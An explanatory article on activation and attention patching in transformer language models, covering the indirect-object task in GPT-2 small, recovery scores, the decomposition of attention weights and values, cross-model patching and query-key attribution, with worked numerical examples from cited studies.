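# Activation and attention patching: measuring and ranking the effect of a model's components

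## How activation patching works

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network contribute to a particular output. A researcher runs the network on one input and records its internal values, then runs it on a second input, replaces one internal value with the corresponding value from the first run, and measures how much the output changes. If the output changes a lot, it depends on something the replaced value carried. Attention patching applies the same operation to attention weights, which determine how much a language model takes from each earlier word, or to the quantities that produce those weights.

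Activation patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the calculations inside it. Researchers usually use it for localisation, which means identifying the components that matter for one behaviour. A component is any part of the network whose value a researcher can replace, from a single neuron to a whole layer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call patching a standard tool for localisation. Most of the work concerns transformer language models, and understanding a patch requires knowing the order in which a transformer does its calculations.

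### Inside a transformer

A language model's software splits a text into pieces called tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A common word or name is usually one token, while a rarer word may be split into several. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a second vector for the token's place in the text. Each position then has its own vector, called the residual stream, which the model keeps updating.

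Each layer reads the residual stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream at a given position is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it.

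A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which are the only components that move information between positions. From the stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, using learned matrices. The head multiplies the query at position i by the key at position j entry by entry, sums the products, and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in each of these two vectors. The result is a score for how much i should take from j, and the head computes one for every position that i may read. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives the attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In language models that generate text from left to right, a mask blocks later positions, so each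 position reads only itself and earlier positions.

The head then takes the average of the value vectors, weighted by the attention weights, and multiplies it by a fourth matrix, W_O. The product is the head's output, which the layer adds to the residual stream at position i. In symbols:

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

output at i = W_O (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ)

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head performs two separable computations. The queries and keys determine where the head reads from, while the values and output matrix determine what it passes on. A patch can change either one without changing the other. The heads in a layer also run in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

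The second part of a layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of neurons that processes each position separately. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the stream. Heads and neurons therefore each contribute one term to a sum. *Weight Patching* (2026) builds on this and uses both as its basic units of intervention.

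After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix to get a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The logits at the last position of the prompt determine the next token. That position is also the only one with access to the entire prompt, so *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats it as the natural place to look for any calculation that needs the full input.

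### A sentence with two names

The standard test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that has 12 layers of 12 heads each, on sentences such as this one:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The correct continuation is "Mary", the person who receives the drink. Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. It suits patching well because the answer is a single token, there is one obvious wrong answer, and a simple rule solves the task: give the name that appears only once.

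Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A positive difference means that the model gives the right name the higher probability. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of cases, but gave it an average probability of only 49 per cent, since the sentence can also continue with words that are not names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to the task because the same model gets some prompts right and others wrong, with an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. That figure need not conflict with the 99.3 per cent, which only compares the two names with each other.

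A patch needs a second prompt. The sentence above is the clean prompt, and Zhang and Nanda make a corrupted one by swapping the name in the second clause:

"When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

Now the right answer is "John". Both prompts are ordinary English sentences with the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. They differ in a single token so that the model computes much the same information in both runs, except about who receives the drink. The shared information includes that the text is English, that it tells a story about a shop, and that a name is likely to come next. Copying a value from one run to the other therefore mainly changes the information about which name is which. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the general point in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching traces the difference between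 the two prompts, and that a different corruption would trace a different property.

### One patch, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one particular attention head, somewhat past the middle of the network, matters for the choice of name.

The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt, which is called the source run, and saves the head's output, one vector for each position. The researcher also records the logits of the two names at the last position. The researcher then runs the model on the corrupted prompt without intervening and records the same two logits as the baseline.

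In the third step, called the target run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again. Every number is the same as in the baseline until the chosen head computes its output. Code then replaces that output with the saved clean vectors. The other heads in the layer keep their corrupted outputs, so the residual stream that leaves the layer is the corrupted stream with only the chosen head's term replaced.

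Then the rest of the network runs as usual. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues describe this as letting later calculations "proceed without further intervention". Later layers recompute their queries, keys, values and neuron activations from the slightly different stream. The measured effect therefore covers every route from the head to the output. The head's term reaches the logits directly, because it stays in the sum, and also influences them through later components that take it as input.

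Indirect routes matter a lot in the two-name task. Wang and colleagues found four heads, in the eighth and ninth layers, that attend from the last position to the second-clause name and write information about it into the stream. Heads in the tenth and eleventh layers use that information in their queries, so they attend less to the repeated name and more to the other one, which they then copy to the output. A patch on one of the four earlier heads works largely by changing where these later heads attend. Freezing the later layers at their corrupted values would remove most of that effect.

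The last step is to read the two logits at the end of the patched run. The table illustrates the whole procedure with invented numbers.

| Run (invented numbers) | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.2 | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| Corrupted | 11.9 | 14.7 | −2.8 |
| Corrupted, with one head's clean output | 12.6 | 13.9 | −1.3 |

The difference is Mary minus John in all three rows, so it is negative in the corrupted run, where the model correctly ranks "John" above "Mary".

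To test every head, the researcher repeats the target run, patching a different head each time. For GPT-2 small that makes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts, and the results usually go into a grid with one coloured cell per head. The same procedure works for the entire residual stream at one layer and position, the output of an MLP, or a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches and moving to finer ones. The example copies clean values into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising, which copies corrupted values into a clean run, is just as common and can give different results.

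### The recovery score

In the table the patch raises the logit difference from −2.8 to −1.3, so the patch effect is 1.5. Whether that is a lot depends on how far apart the two unpatched runs were. Researchers therefore usually divide by that gap:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

With the invented numbers, the score is (−1.3 + 2.8) / (3.2 + 2.8) = 1.5 / 6.0 = 0.25. A score of 0 means that the patch did not change the output measure, and a score of 1 means that it restored the full clean value. Patching this head closes a quarter of the gap between the corrupted and clean values. The model's answer is still "John" after the patch, so counting changed answers would not have detected this effect.

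The architecture alone determines the patching score at two places, which makes those scores useful checks on the code, while patches between the two places give the informative results. The two prompts are identical up to the name in the second clause, and the mask keeps later tokens from influencing earlier positions. Every internal value at "When Mary and John went to the store," is therefore the same in both runs, and a patch there must score exactly 0. A patch that replaces the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer must score exactly 1, because the logits depend on nothing else. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* mentions this second result as expected.

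The score can be above 1 or below 0. When Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the four heads described above, all at once, the score was 1.04. Two other heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name even on clean prompts, so writing their clean outputs into a corrupted run can move the logit difference further from its clean value, which gives a negative score.

*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) applies patching to models that answer questions about pictures. The clean and corrupted inputs had the same question, such as whether one object is to the left or right of another, but the two objects were swapped in the picture. Recovery per head ranged from −0.28 to 1.0 in the language part of Gemma3-4B (272 heads) and from −0.08 to 0.26 in InternVL3.5-4B (1,152 heads). Most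 heads in each model had little influence, and a few had much more. Heads in the part that encodes the picture all scored about zero.

Stöhr and colleagues kept only those pairs on which the model answered both versions correctly. One reason to do this is that if the model prefers the same answer in both runs, the clean and corrupted values may be close together. The formula's denominator is then near zero, and a trivial change in the output can produce a very large score. Scores from single pairs are also noisy, so studies average over many; Zhang and Nanda used 500 two-name prompts.

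The fraction can also be computed from measures other than logits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right, uses the probability of the correct answer in the same formula and expresses the result as a percentage.

### Origins and names

The idea behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that does not. In the textbook example, a drug gives patients a headache, and some of them take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. Mediation analysis is used to work out how much of the outcome is due to the drug itself and how much to the aspirin.

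In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied causal mediation analysis to language models to measure how individual neurons and attention heads contribute to gender bias. In their worked example, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13. To find out how much of this change passes through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the text, set the neuron to the value it takes when the text has "man", and measured the ratio again. This is activation patching, though they didn't call it that. They did the same with the attention weights of individual heads.

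A researcher can run a neural network on the same sentence as many times as they like, altering any internal value, and compare the results. Vig and colleagues point to this as a major advantage. In a drug study, a doctor cannot both give a patient the drug and withhold it, and so never observes both outcomes in the same person.

Their method was also a response to dissatisfaction with the tools of the time. An attention map, a picture of a head's attention weights, shows where the head reads but not whether the output depends on what it reads. Probing, in which a researcher trains a separate classifier to detect a property in a model's activations, can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

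*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the first signs of patching to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began to force single neurons on or off and to alter activations directly. It credits Vig and colleagues (2020) with making the approach widely known. Also in 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts used the same operation, which they called interchange intervention, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They studied a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They exchanged vectors between pairs of examples about seven million times at a single location in the network, and checked whether the output changed as a short hand-written algorithm predicted. The changes matched the predictions on several subsets of the data, the largest with 98 examples.

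Meng and colleagues called their 2022 version "causal tracing". They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its subject, such as the name of a landmark, and then restored single clean vectors to see where the model recovers a fact about that subject. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, the correct answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run. Restoring the most effective single vector at the subject's last token raised it back to an average of 19.5 per cent in the corrupted run.

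Researchers no longer use these names consistently. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but notes that some researchers use "activation patch" more loosely. "Resample ablation" usually refers to noising, where a value from the corrupted run replaces one in the clean run. "Causal tracing" can mean either the version with random noise or denoising in general, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the term. The names for the two runs also vary. The same run is called the target in one study, the destination in another and the base in a third.

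## Patching attention weights, queries, keys, values and head outputs

The patch in the two-name example replaced a head's complete output. A large effect from such a patch means that the head matters, but the effect has two possible explanations. The head may attend to different positions in the clean and corrupted runs, or it may attend to the same position but receive different information from it. Researchers distinguish between these explanations by patching the quantities inside the head one at a time.

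### Where a patch can go

| Patched quantity | What the patch tests |
|---|---|
| Query | Whether the answer depends on what the head looks for |
| Keys | Whether it depends on how positions match the query |
| Attention weights | Whether it depends on where the head reads |
| Values | Whether it depends on what the head finds there |
| Output | Whether it depends on either |

Queries and keys affect a head's output only through the attention weights. Patching a query changes one row of weights, because a query belongs to one reading position, while patching a key can change many rows, because every later position can read it. A query patch pairs the source run's query with the target run's keys, and the resulting weights may match neither run. Copying the query and all the keys it can read gives the head exactly the source run's weights at that position. Copying the values too gives the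 source run's output there.

A researcher has to patch attention weights a whole row at a time, because each row sums to one and replacing a single weight would break that sum unless the researcher rescaled the rest.

### Splitting a change into weights and values

Write α and v for the weights and values in the target run, and α′ and v′ for those in the source run. Before the matrix W_O, the head's output is the sum of αv over the positions it reads. An output patch changes this to the sum of α′v′. Writing α′ as α + (α′ − α) and v′ as v + (v′ − v), and then multiplying out, gives the change at each position:

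α′v′ − αv = (α′ − α)v + α(v′ − v) + (α′ − α)(v′ − v)

The first term is the effect of patching only the weights, and the second is the effect of patching only the values. The third, the cross term, appears only when both change. Take a head that reads two positions, with a single number as the value at each:

| Patch | Weights | Values | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.9, 0.1) | (4, 0) | 3.6 | |
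| Weights only | (0.2, 0.8) | (4, 0) | 0.8 | −2.8 |
| Values only | (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 3) | 1.2 | −2.4 |
| Both | (0.2, 0.8) | (1, 3) | 2.6 | −1.0 |

The separate changes add up to −5.2, but patching both the weights and the values changes the output by only −1.0. The cross term accounts for the difference: (−0.7)(−3) + (0.7)(3) = +4.2. In the source run, the head attends mainly to the second position, where the value is 3. The weight patch moves most of the attention to that position while its value is still 0. The value patch leaves most of the attention on the first position, where the value drops from 4 to 1. Each patch alone lowers the output a lot because the source run puts its larger weight on its larger value, and the patch copies only the weights or only the values.

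There is therefore no single correct figure for how much of the change the weights account for. Patching the weights first lowers the output by 2.8, but patching them after the values raises it by 1.4, from 1.2 to 2.6. Averaging over the two orders gives −0.7 for the weights and −0.3 for the values. These add up to the total change of −1.0, but no actual patch produces either average.

The cross term is zero if, at every position, either the attention weight or the value is the same in both runs. This happens in the two-name task for a head that attends only to the names in the first clause. The values at those names are the same in both runs, so any change in what the head copies must come from its attention weights.

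The formula is exact for the head's output, and W_O preserves it because matrix multiplication is linear. Later layers are not linear, so the effect on the logits need not split in the same way. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, patched the two parts separately in Pythia-410M, a small open language model. They measured how the model's preference between two answer words changed when a prompt of repeated letters had 150 Bs and 50 Cs instead of 50 Bs and 150 Cs. A patch scored 1 if it reproduced this change exactly and 0 if it reproduced none of it. With all the Bs placed before the Cs, patching the output of a single head scored 0.97, patching only its attention pattern scored 0.35, and patching only what it read and wrote scored 0.88. The last two scores add up to more than 0.97, and Li and colleagues warn against treating them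 as shares of the whole effect.

### A different answer for each kind of information

A change in logit difference measures the size of a patch's effect but doesn't identify the information the patch transferred. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed their prompts so that the model's answer would identify this information. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Each picture was a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside. The question asked for the letter inside one shape.

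The source and target runs used different pictures and questions. In an invented pair that follows the same rules, the target question asks for the letter in the star, and the source question asks for the letter in the heart.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target picture | star, A | heart, B | circle, C | square, E |
| Source picture | circle, F | square, G | heart, H | star, M |

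Without a patch, the target run gives A and the source run gives H. If a patch transfers the request for a heart, the model should locate the heart in the target picture and answer B. If it transfers the source picture's layout, the model should locate the star in panel 4, where it is in the source picture, and answer E. If it transfers the location computed in the source run, panel 3, the model should answer C. An answer of H would mean that the patch had copied the source run's finished answer.

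Gandikota and colleagues first patched the whole residual stream at the last token of the prompt, a colon, one layer at a time. Up to layer 20, the target run kept its own answer in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. From layer 23 to layer 29, it usually gave the answer that indicates a transferred location, with a peak of 78.6 per cent at layer 24. From layer 30, it gave the source run's answer in at least 95 per cent of cases. The residual stream at the colon therefore encodes a location in earlier layers than it encodes a letter.

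To find the heads that compute this location, they patched each of the 1,152 heads separately on 200 discovery pairs. They ranked the heads by how much each patch raised the logit of the expected letter relative to the target run's own letter. They then patched the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together on 100 validation pairs, and kept the smallest group that produced the expected answer in at least 80 per cent of cases. The results come from 500 further pairs that were not used to rank the heads or choose the group size. For comparison, they patched random groups of the same size from the same layers, excluding the selected heads.

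The table gives the results of patches at the word that names the shape. The letters refer to the invented pair above.

| Copied from the source run | Heads | Expected answer | Cases with that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 8 | B (request) | 81.0% |
| Keys of the picture | 8 | E (layout) | 83.1% |
| Queries and keys of the picture | 10 | C (location) | 95.0% |
| Values of the picture | 16 | A (no change) | 95.4% |
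| Head outputs | 16 | C (location) | 85.9% |

Random groups produced the expected change in at most 0.1 per cent of cases. The queries carry the request and the keys carry the layout, and together they determine a location. Copying the source picture's values made almost no difference, although its letters were entirely different. These heads, which Gandikota and colleagues call binding heads, pass on the answer's location but not its content.

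The separation is not perfect, as the query patch transferred the source run's location instead of its request in 8.1 per cent of cases. The selected heads span several layers, and the later ones compute their queries from a stream that already contains part of the location. When the researchers ranked heads by how much they moved the request minus how much they moved the location, the query patch transferred the request in 94.5 per cent of cases and the location in none, but this required patching 128 heads instead of eight. Copying the values alone for the ten query and key heads left the answer unchanged in 96.8 per cent of cases, but adding them to the patch on queries and keys lowered its success rate from 95.0 to 82.6 per cent.

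The model must still move the location from the shape word to the colon, where it writes its answer. Sixteen heads at the colon, called relay heads, do most of this. Copying the values they read from earlier tokens transferred the location in 87.5 per cent of cases. To check that the two groups form a chain, the researchers patched the binding heads but restored the relay heads' original values. The model then gave the target run's own answer again in 99.8 per cent of cases.

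A third group of 32 heads, the gaze heads, uses the location to read the letter. Copying their queries at the colon moved the answer to the source run's panel in 74.0 per cent of cases, compared with none for random heads. Copying the values they read from the picture made the model give the letter that the source picture has in the target run's panel (F in the invented pair) in 93.7 per cent of cases. The gaze heads' values thus supply the letter, whereas values have almost no effect in the binding heads.

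The same approach worked on questions with several answers. On strips of six panels, the model listed the letters in every panel that contained the named shape. To keep its place in the list, it could track the number of answers so far, the set of finished panels, or the last panel it reached. To test these possibilities, the researchers copied the residual stream at a comma from a source run that had already answered from panels 2 and 4 into a target run that had not started answering. The target picture had matching shapes in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, so a count of two would lead to panel 3, a set of finished panels to panel 1, and a last position to panel 6. Most answers fitted a count when the patch was at layers 13 to 18, but 98.4 per cent fitted a last position when it was at layer 20.

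A key patch then showed how the model determines that position. The researchers gave the binding heads at the last written letter the keys from a source picture in which that letter was one panel further to the right. The model continued as if it had already reached the later panel in 84.2 per cent of cases, and in none when they patched random heads instead.

Most of these results carried over, with the same heads, when the question named a colour or a drawn object instead of a shape. The gaze heads, found in a search that used single letters, had the narrower role of reading single letters. When the panels contained three-letter words and the model had to write the whole word, copying the values these heads read produced the source picture's word in only 1.4 per cent of cases, and its first letter in another 15.8 per cent.

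### Matching positions and shared keys

Patching attention weights requires prompts whose positions correspond. A row of weights has one entry for every position the head can attend to, so a row from a longer prompt does not fit a shorter one. Even if the prompts are equally long, the copied weights point to the wrong words when the names are in different places. In the four-panel task, the two prompts had the same number of tokens, and their text differed only in the word for the shape.

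The need for matching token positions limits what researchers can study. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested how language models cope with text damaged by deleting words, replacing words, scrambling spellings or inserting irrelevant sentences. For the patching experiments on pretrained models, they could use only replacement and scrambled spelling, because deletions and insertions shift the position of every later token.

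A head's output has the same size regardless of prompt length, so researchers can copy it between prompts of different lengths if they choose positions with the same role. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave Gemma 2-2B short patterns to complete, preceded by either one worked example (11 tokens in total) or ten (65 tokens). Copying the outputs of selected heads from the ten-example prompts into the one-example prompts raised accuracy on one rule from 17 to 88 per cent. Copying attention weights instead would have required a rule for fitting 65 weights into 11 positions.

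Models with rotary position encoding rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the attention score between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are. A query saved after this rotation keeps the angle of its original position. If it is patched in at a different position, the head's scores will be based on distances from the original position instead of the new one. Gandikota and colleagues could copy queries after the rotation because their two runs used the same positions.

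Many recent models also share keys and values between heads to save memory. Qwen3-VL-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads use each set. Llama 3.1-8B has the same ratio, while Gemma 2-2B has two heads per set. Overwriting a shared key changes the attention weights of every head that uses it, so the measured effect is that of the whole group. To patch the keys for one head, Gandikota and colleagues recomputed only that head's scores with the source run's keys and left the stored keys unchanged. Wessel avoids the problem by patching each head's output, which is always separate.

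### Copying, blocking, forcing and evening out attention

Researchers also change attention weights without taking them from another run. They can block a position by setting its score to a very large negative number before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. They can force a head onto one position by blocking all the others. They can also make the weights uniform, so that the head takes the same share from every position. In the example with values of 4 and 0, these interventions give different results:

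| Intervention | Weights | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from the source run | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.8 | −2.8 |
| Block the first position | (0, 1) | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| Force onto the first position | (1, 0) | 4.0 | +0.4 |
| Make uniform | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | −1.6 |

Copied weights are ones the head produced on a real prompt, but they act on another prompt's values. Vig and colleagues used copied weights in their 2020 work on gender bias. Blocking a position removes its contribution and also increases the contributions of the others, because the softmax redistributes the lost weight among them. If a head has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first position changes them to 0, 0.75 and 0.25, so the head takes two and a half times as much from each of the other two. Uniform weights remove the head's selectivity but still let through an average of everything it can read. Forced weights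 can be more extreme than any the head produces by itself.

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. After "The woman by the window is", the word "amused" fits the woman and "dusty" fits the window. The researchers forced all four heads to attend only to "window", the wrong noun, and measured whether the model still preferred words that suited the real subject. On their scale, 1 means the model behaves as if the subject were the only noun in the sentence, and 0 means it behaves as if the wrong noun were. The average over their sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the correct noun as the subject.

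They compared this with the same intervention on random groups of four heads. On a measure based on pairs of words, the random groups had the larger effect in 12.3 per cent of resampled comparisons, above their 5 per cent limit for calling the four heads special. On a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5 per cent. The evidence for a special role is therefore mixed, and it comes from 48 sentences that all have the same structure.

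A small effect from blocking or forcing can also mean that the information has another route. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the gaze heads from attending to the picture, the model still answered correctly in 88.2 per cent of cases, because information about the letter had also reached the tokens between the shape word and the colon. When they blocked both routes, only 2.6 per cent of answers stayed correct. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a similar case in a small transformer. Removing the second layer's attention left one copying task largely intact, because the first layer had already done it. Yet putting clean keys and values into the second layer restored the task in a corrupted run, which shows that the second layer could do it too.

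### Large attention weights with small effects

Someone reading an attention map may assume that the positions with the largest weights are the most important. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) compares attention with patch effects in a two-layer transformer trained on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation, and its rank is the number of independent rational solutions that each generate infinitely many others. The model took 128 numbers per curve as input and predicted whether the rank was 0 or 1, with about 99 per cent accuracy. The number at each prime position p comes from counting the curve's solutions modulo p.

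In Konda's comparison, the largest attention weight was 0.101, which one first-layer head gave to the number for the prime 11. Patching that position had an effect below 0.01, too small to rank among the ten largest. The same head gave the number for the prime 31 a weight below 0.01, but patching that position had the largest effect, 0.034.

| Position | Attention weight in one first-layer head | Patch effect |
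|---|---|---|
| Prime 11 | 0.101 | below 0.01 |
| Prime 13 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| Prime 31 | below 0.01 | 0.034 |

The decomposition explains why a position with a large attention weight can have a small effect. If only the value at that position changes, the head's output changes by α(v′ − v), which is small when the two values are similar, even if α is large. The part of the value that changed may also have no effect on later layers. A position with a small weight in one head can still matter because other heads attend to it.

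Konda's attention weights come from a single head, while the patch replaced the whole residual stream at a position and so included every head's use of it. The comparison therefore shows that one head's attention map is a poor guide to a position's total effect, but it does not show how much that head contributed. The effects are also small. Even for the prime 31, the patch closed only 3.4 per cent of the gap between the two runs, on average over 200 pairs. Attention was a good guide at a coarser level. Across 50 separately trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads gave more weight to prime positions than to others, which fits the mathematics, because the values at primes determine the rest.

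*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares whole heads in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in the model's first layer had the same attention entropy (a measure of how widely attention is spread) on one dataset, 0.22. Removing one had a large effect, but removing the other had almost none.

Whether researchers select heads by attention or by effect also changes which heads they find. Before the four-panel study, two members of the same group had observed where heads attend and found some that attend to the part of a comic strip the model is describing. Gandikota and colleagues compared the top 100 of those heads with the 32 they had found by patching. Copying queries moved the answer in 64.2 per cent of cases with the 100 heads and 74.0 per cent with the 32. Copying the picture's values moved it in 50.0 and 93.7 per cent of cases, respectively.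 Of the 32 heads, 23 were also among the 100, so selecting by attention found many of the right heads along with many that mattered less. The comparison somewhat favours patching, since the 32 came from a search on the same kind of question used in the test.

### Copying attention from another model

The source and target runs can also use the same prompt in two different models. In this version, which *Weight Patching* calls cross-model activation patching, researchers patch a value from a specially trained model into the original model. The positions match because the prompt is the same, and the patch traces what the extra training changed.

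In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the two-name task. After three epochs, the mean logit difference had risen from 3.56 to 11.56. They then copied attention patterns, one head at a time, from the fine-tuned model into the original. With the new patterns, the heads that Wang and colleagues had already linked to the task performed their functions more strongly. The values and all later layers still came from the original model, so at least part of the improvement came from attending to more useful positions.

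Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, copied keys and values, rather than weights, between models. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new word. They trained versions of three models on 12 tasks, then had each original model write its answer using the trained version's stored keys and values. Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly carried over, but skills such as extracting records into a fixed format mostly did not. Giving the trained model the original's keys and values removed most of the habits.

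The receiving model still computed its own queries in this experiment, so it also computed new attention weights. A successful transfer could mean that the new keys shifted its attention to different tokens, or that the new values supplied different content at the same tokens. Patching keys and values separately would help distinguish the two explanations. Patching keys and values across models also requires both models to represent information in compatible ways, which is plausible when one is a lightly retrained copy of the other. Attention weights only specify how much a head attends to each position, so they can be patched into any model with a corresponding head and the same tokens.

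### Explaining the weights themselves

Patching attention weights can show that where a head attends affects the answer, but not why it attends there. Methods that hold attention fixed have the same limitation. Researchers at Anthropic drew attribution graphs, diagrams that trace how features inside a model lead to its answer. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that tends to be active for one recognisable kind of content. To keep the calculations linear, the researchers froze every attention weight at its value on the prompt.

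*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what this leaves out. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier graph traced the answer to the first "Sally", which shows that the model copied the name but not why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

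Their method, query-key attribution, goes back to the score before the softmax. The head computes its query and key from the stream with the matrices W_Q and W_K, so if the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Let the stream at the reading position be the sum of sₐuₐ, where uₐ is a feature's direction and sₐ its strength, and let the stream at the other position be the sum of t_b w_b. Then:

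score = Σₐ Σ_b sₐ t_b (W_Q uₐ) · (W_K w_b) / √d

Each term pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature, so researchers can list the pairs that contributed most. Extra terms cover constant offsets and the part of the residual stream that the features don't capture. The method also computes head loadings, which measure how much each head contributed to a particular link in the graph. Researchers can use these to decide which heads' scores are worth explaining.

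At the second "Aunt", the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only in the keys of those heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Because they left the values unchanged, the effect must have started with a change in where these heads attended.

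When the model answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended to "banana" if the colour in the question matched, and another set did so if it did not. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers had expected the model to first work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question.

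The formula explains attention scores, but each attention weight depends on the scores at every position. Adding 5 to all of a head's scores changes none of its weights, so a pair of features can contribute a lot to the score at "Sally" without explaining why the head attends to "Sally" over other positions. The pair explains this only if it contributes more at "Sally" than elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to pick out those that kept a head from attending to a position. The explanation can also be incomplete. In a multiple-choice question, they found heads attending to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but could not fully trace how the model had worked out which option was correct.

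The method also depends on having a good list of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for directions in the query-key space itself and attribute attention scores to the directions in which queries and keys align. Whichever list researchers use, the features that attract a head's attention may differ from those it passes on. For example, a head may attend to "Sally" because the word follows "Aunt", but copy only the name. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) acknowledges this possible difference, but searches for features that do both.

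## Which direction to patch, and what the effect then shows

Denoising measures how far clean values restore the clean answer in a corrupted run, and noising measures how far corrupted values weaken it in a clean run. The two effects often differ in size because the patched component works together with others, which start from corrupted values in denoising and from clean values in noising.

### Two heads feeding one output

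Suppose heads A and B each send a signal that is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a later component combines the two signals into an output. In one circuit, the output is 1 if either signal is 1, and in another, it is 1 only if both are. For comparison, the table also includes a third circuit, in which each signal adds 0.5 to the output.

| Patch | Either head suffices | Both heads needed | Heads add up |
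|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise one head | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Denoise both heads | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Noise one head | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Noise both heads | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the circuit needs both heads, denoising only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If either head suffices, noising only one has no effect because the other still supplies the clean signal. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two cases to argue that neither direction is better in general. In a real transformer, two components may both be needed when one depends on the other, while either can suffice when redundant heads work in parallel.

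The MLPs of GPT-2 small may be an example of redundancy. The model could still do the two-name task when Wang and colleagues replaced the output of any single MLP after the first layer with an average value, but not when they replaced the outputs of all these MLPs at once. The same pattern would appear if each MLP made a small separate contribution, so it does not prove that any of them can compensate for the loss of another.

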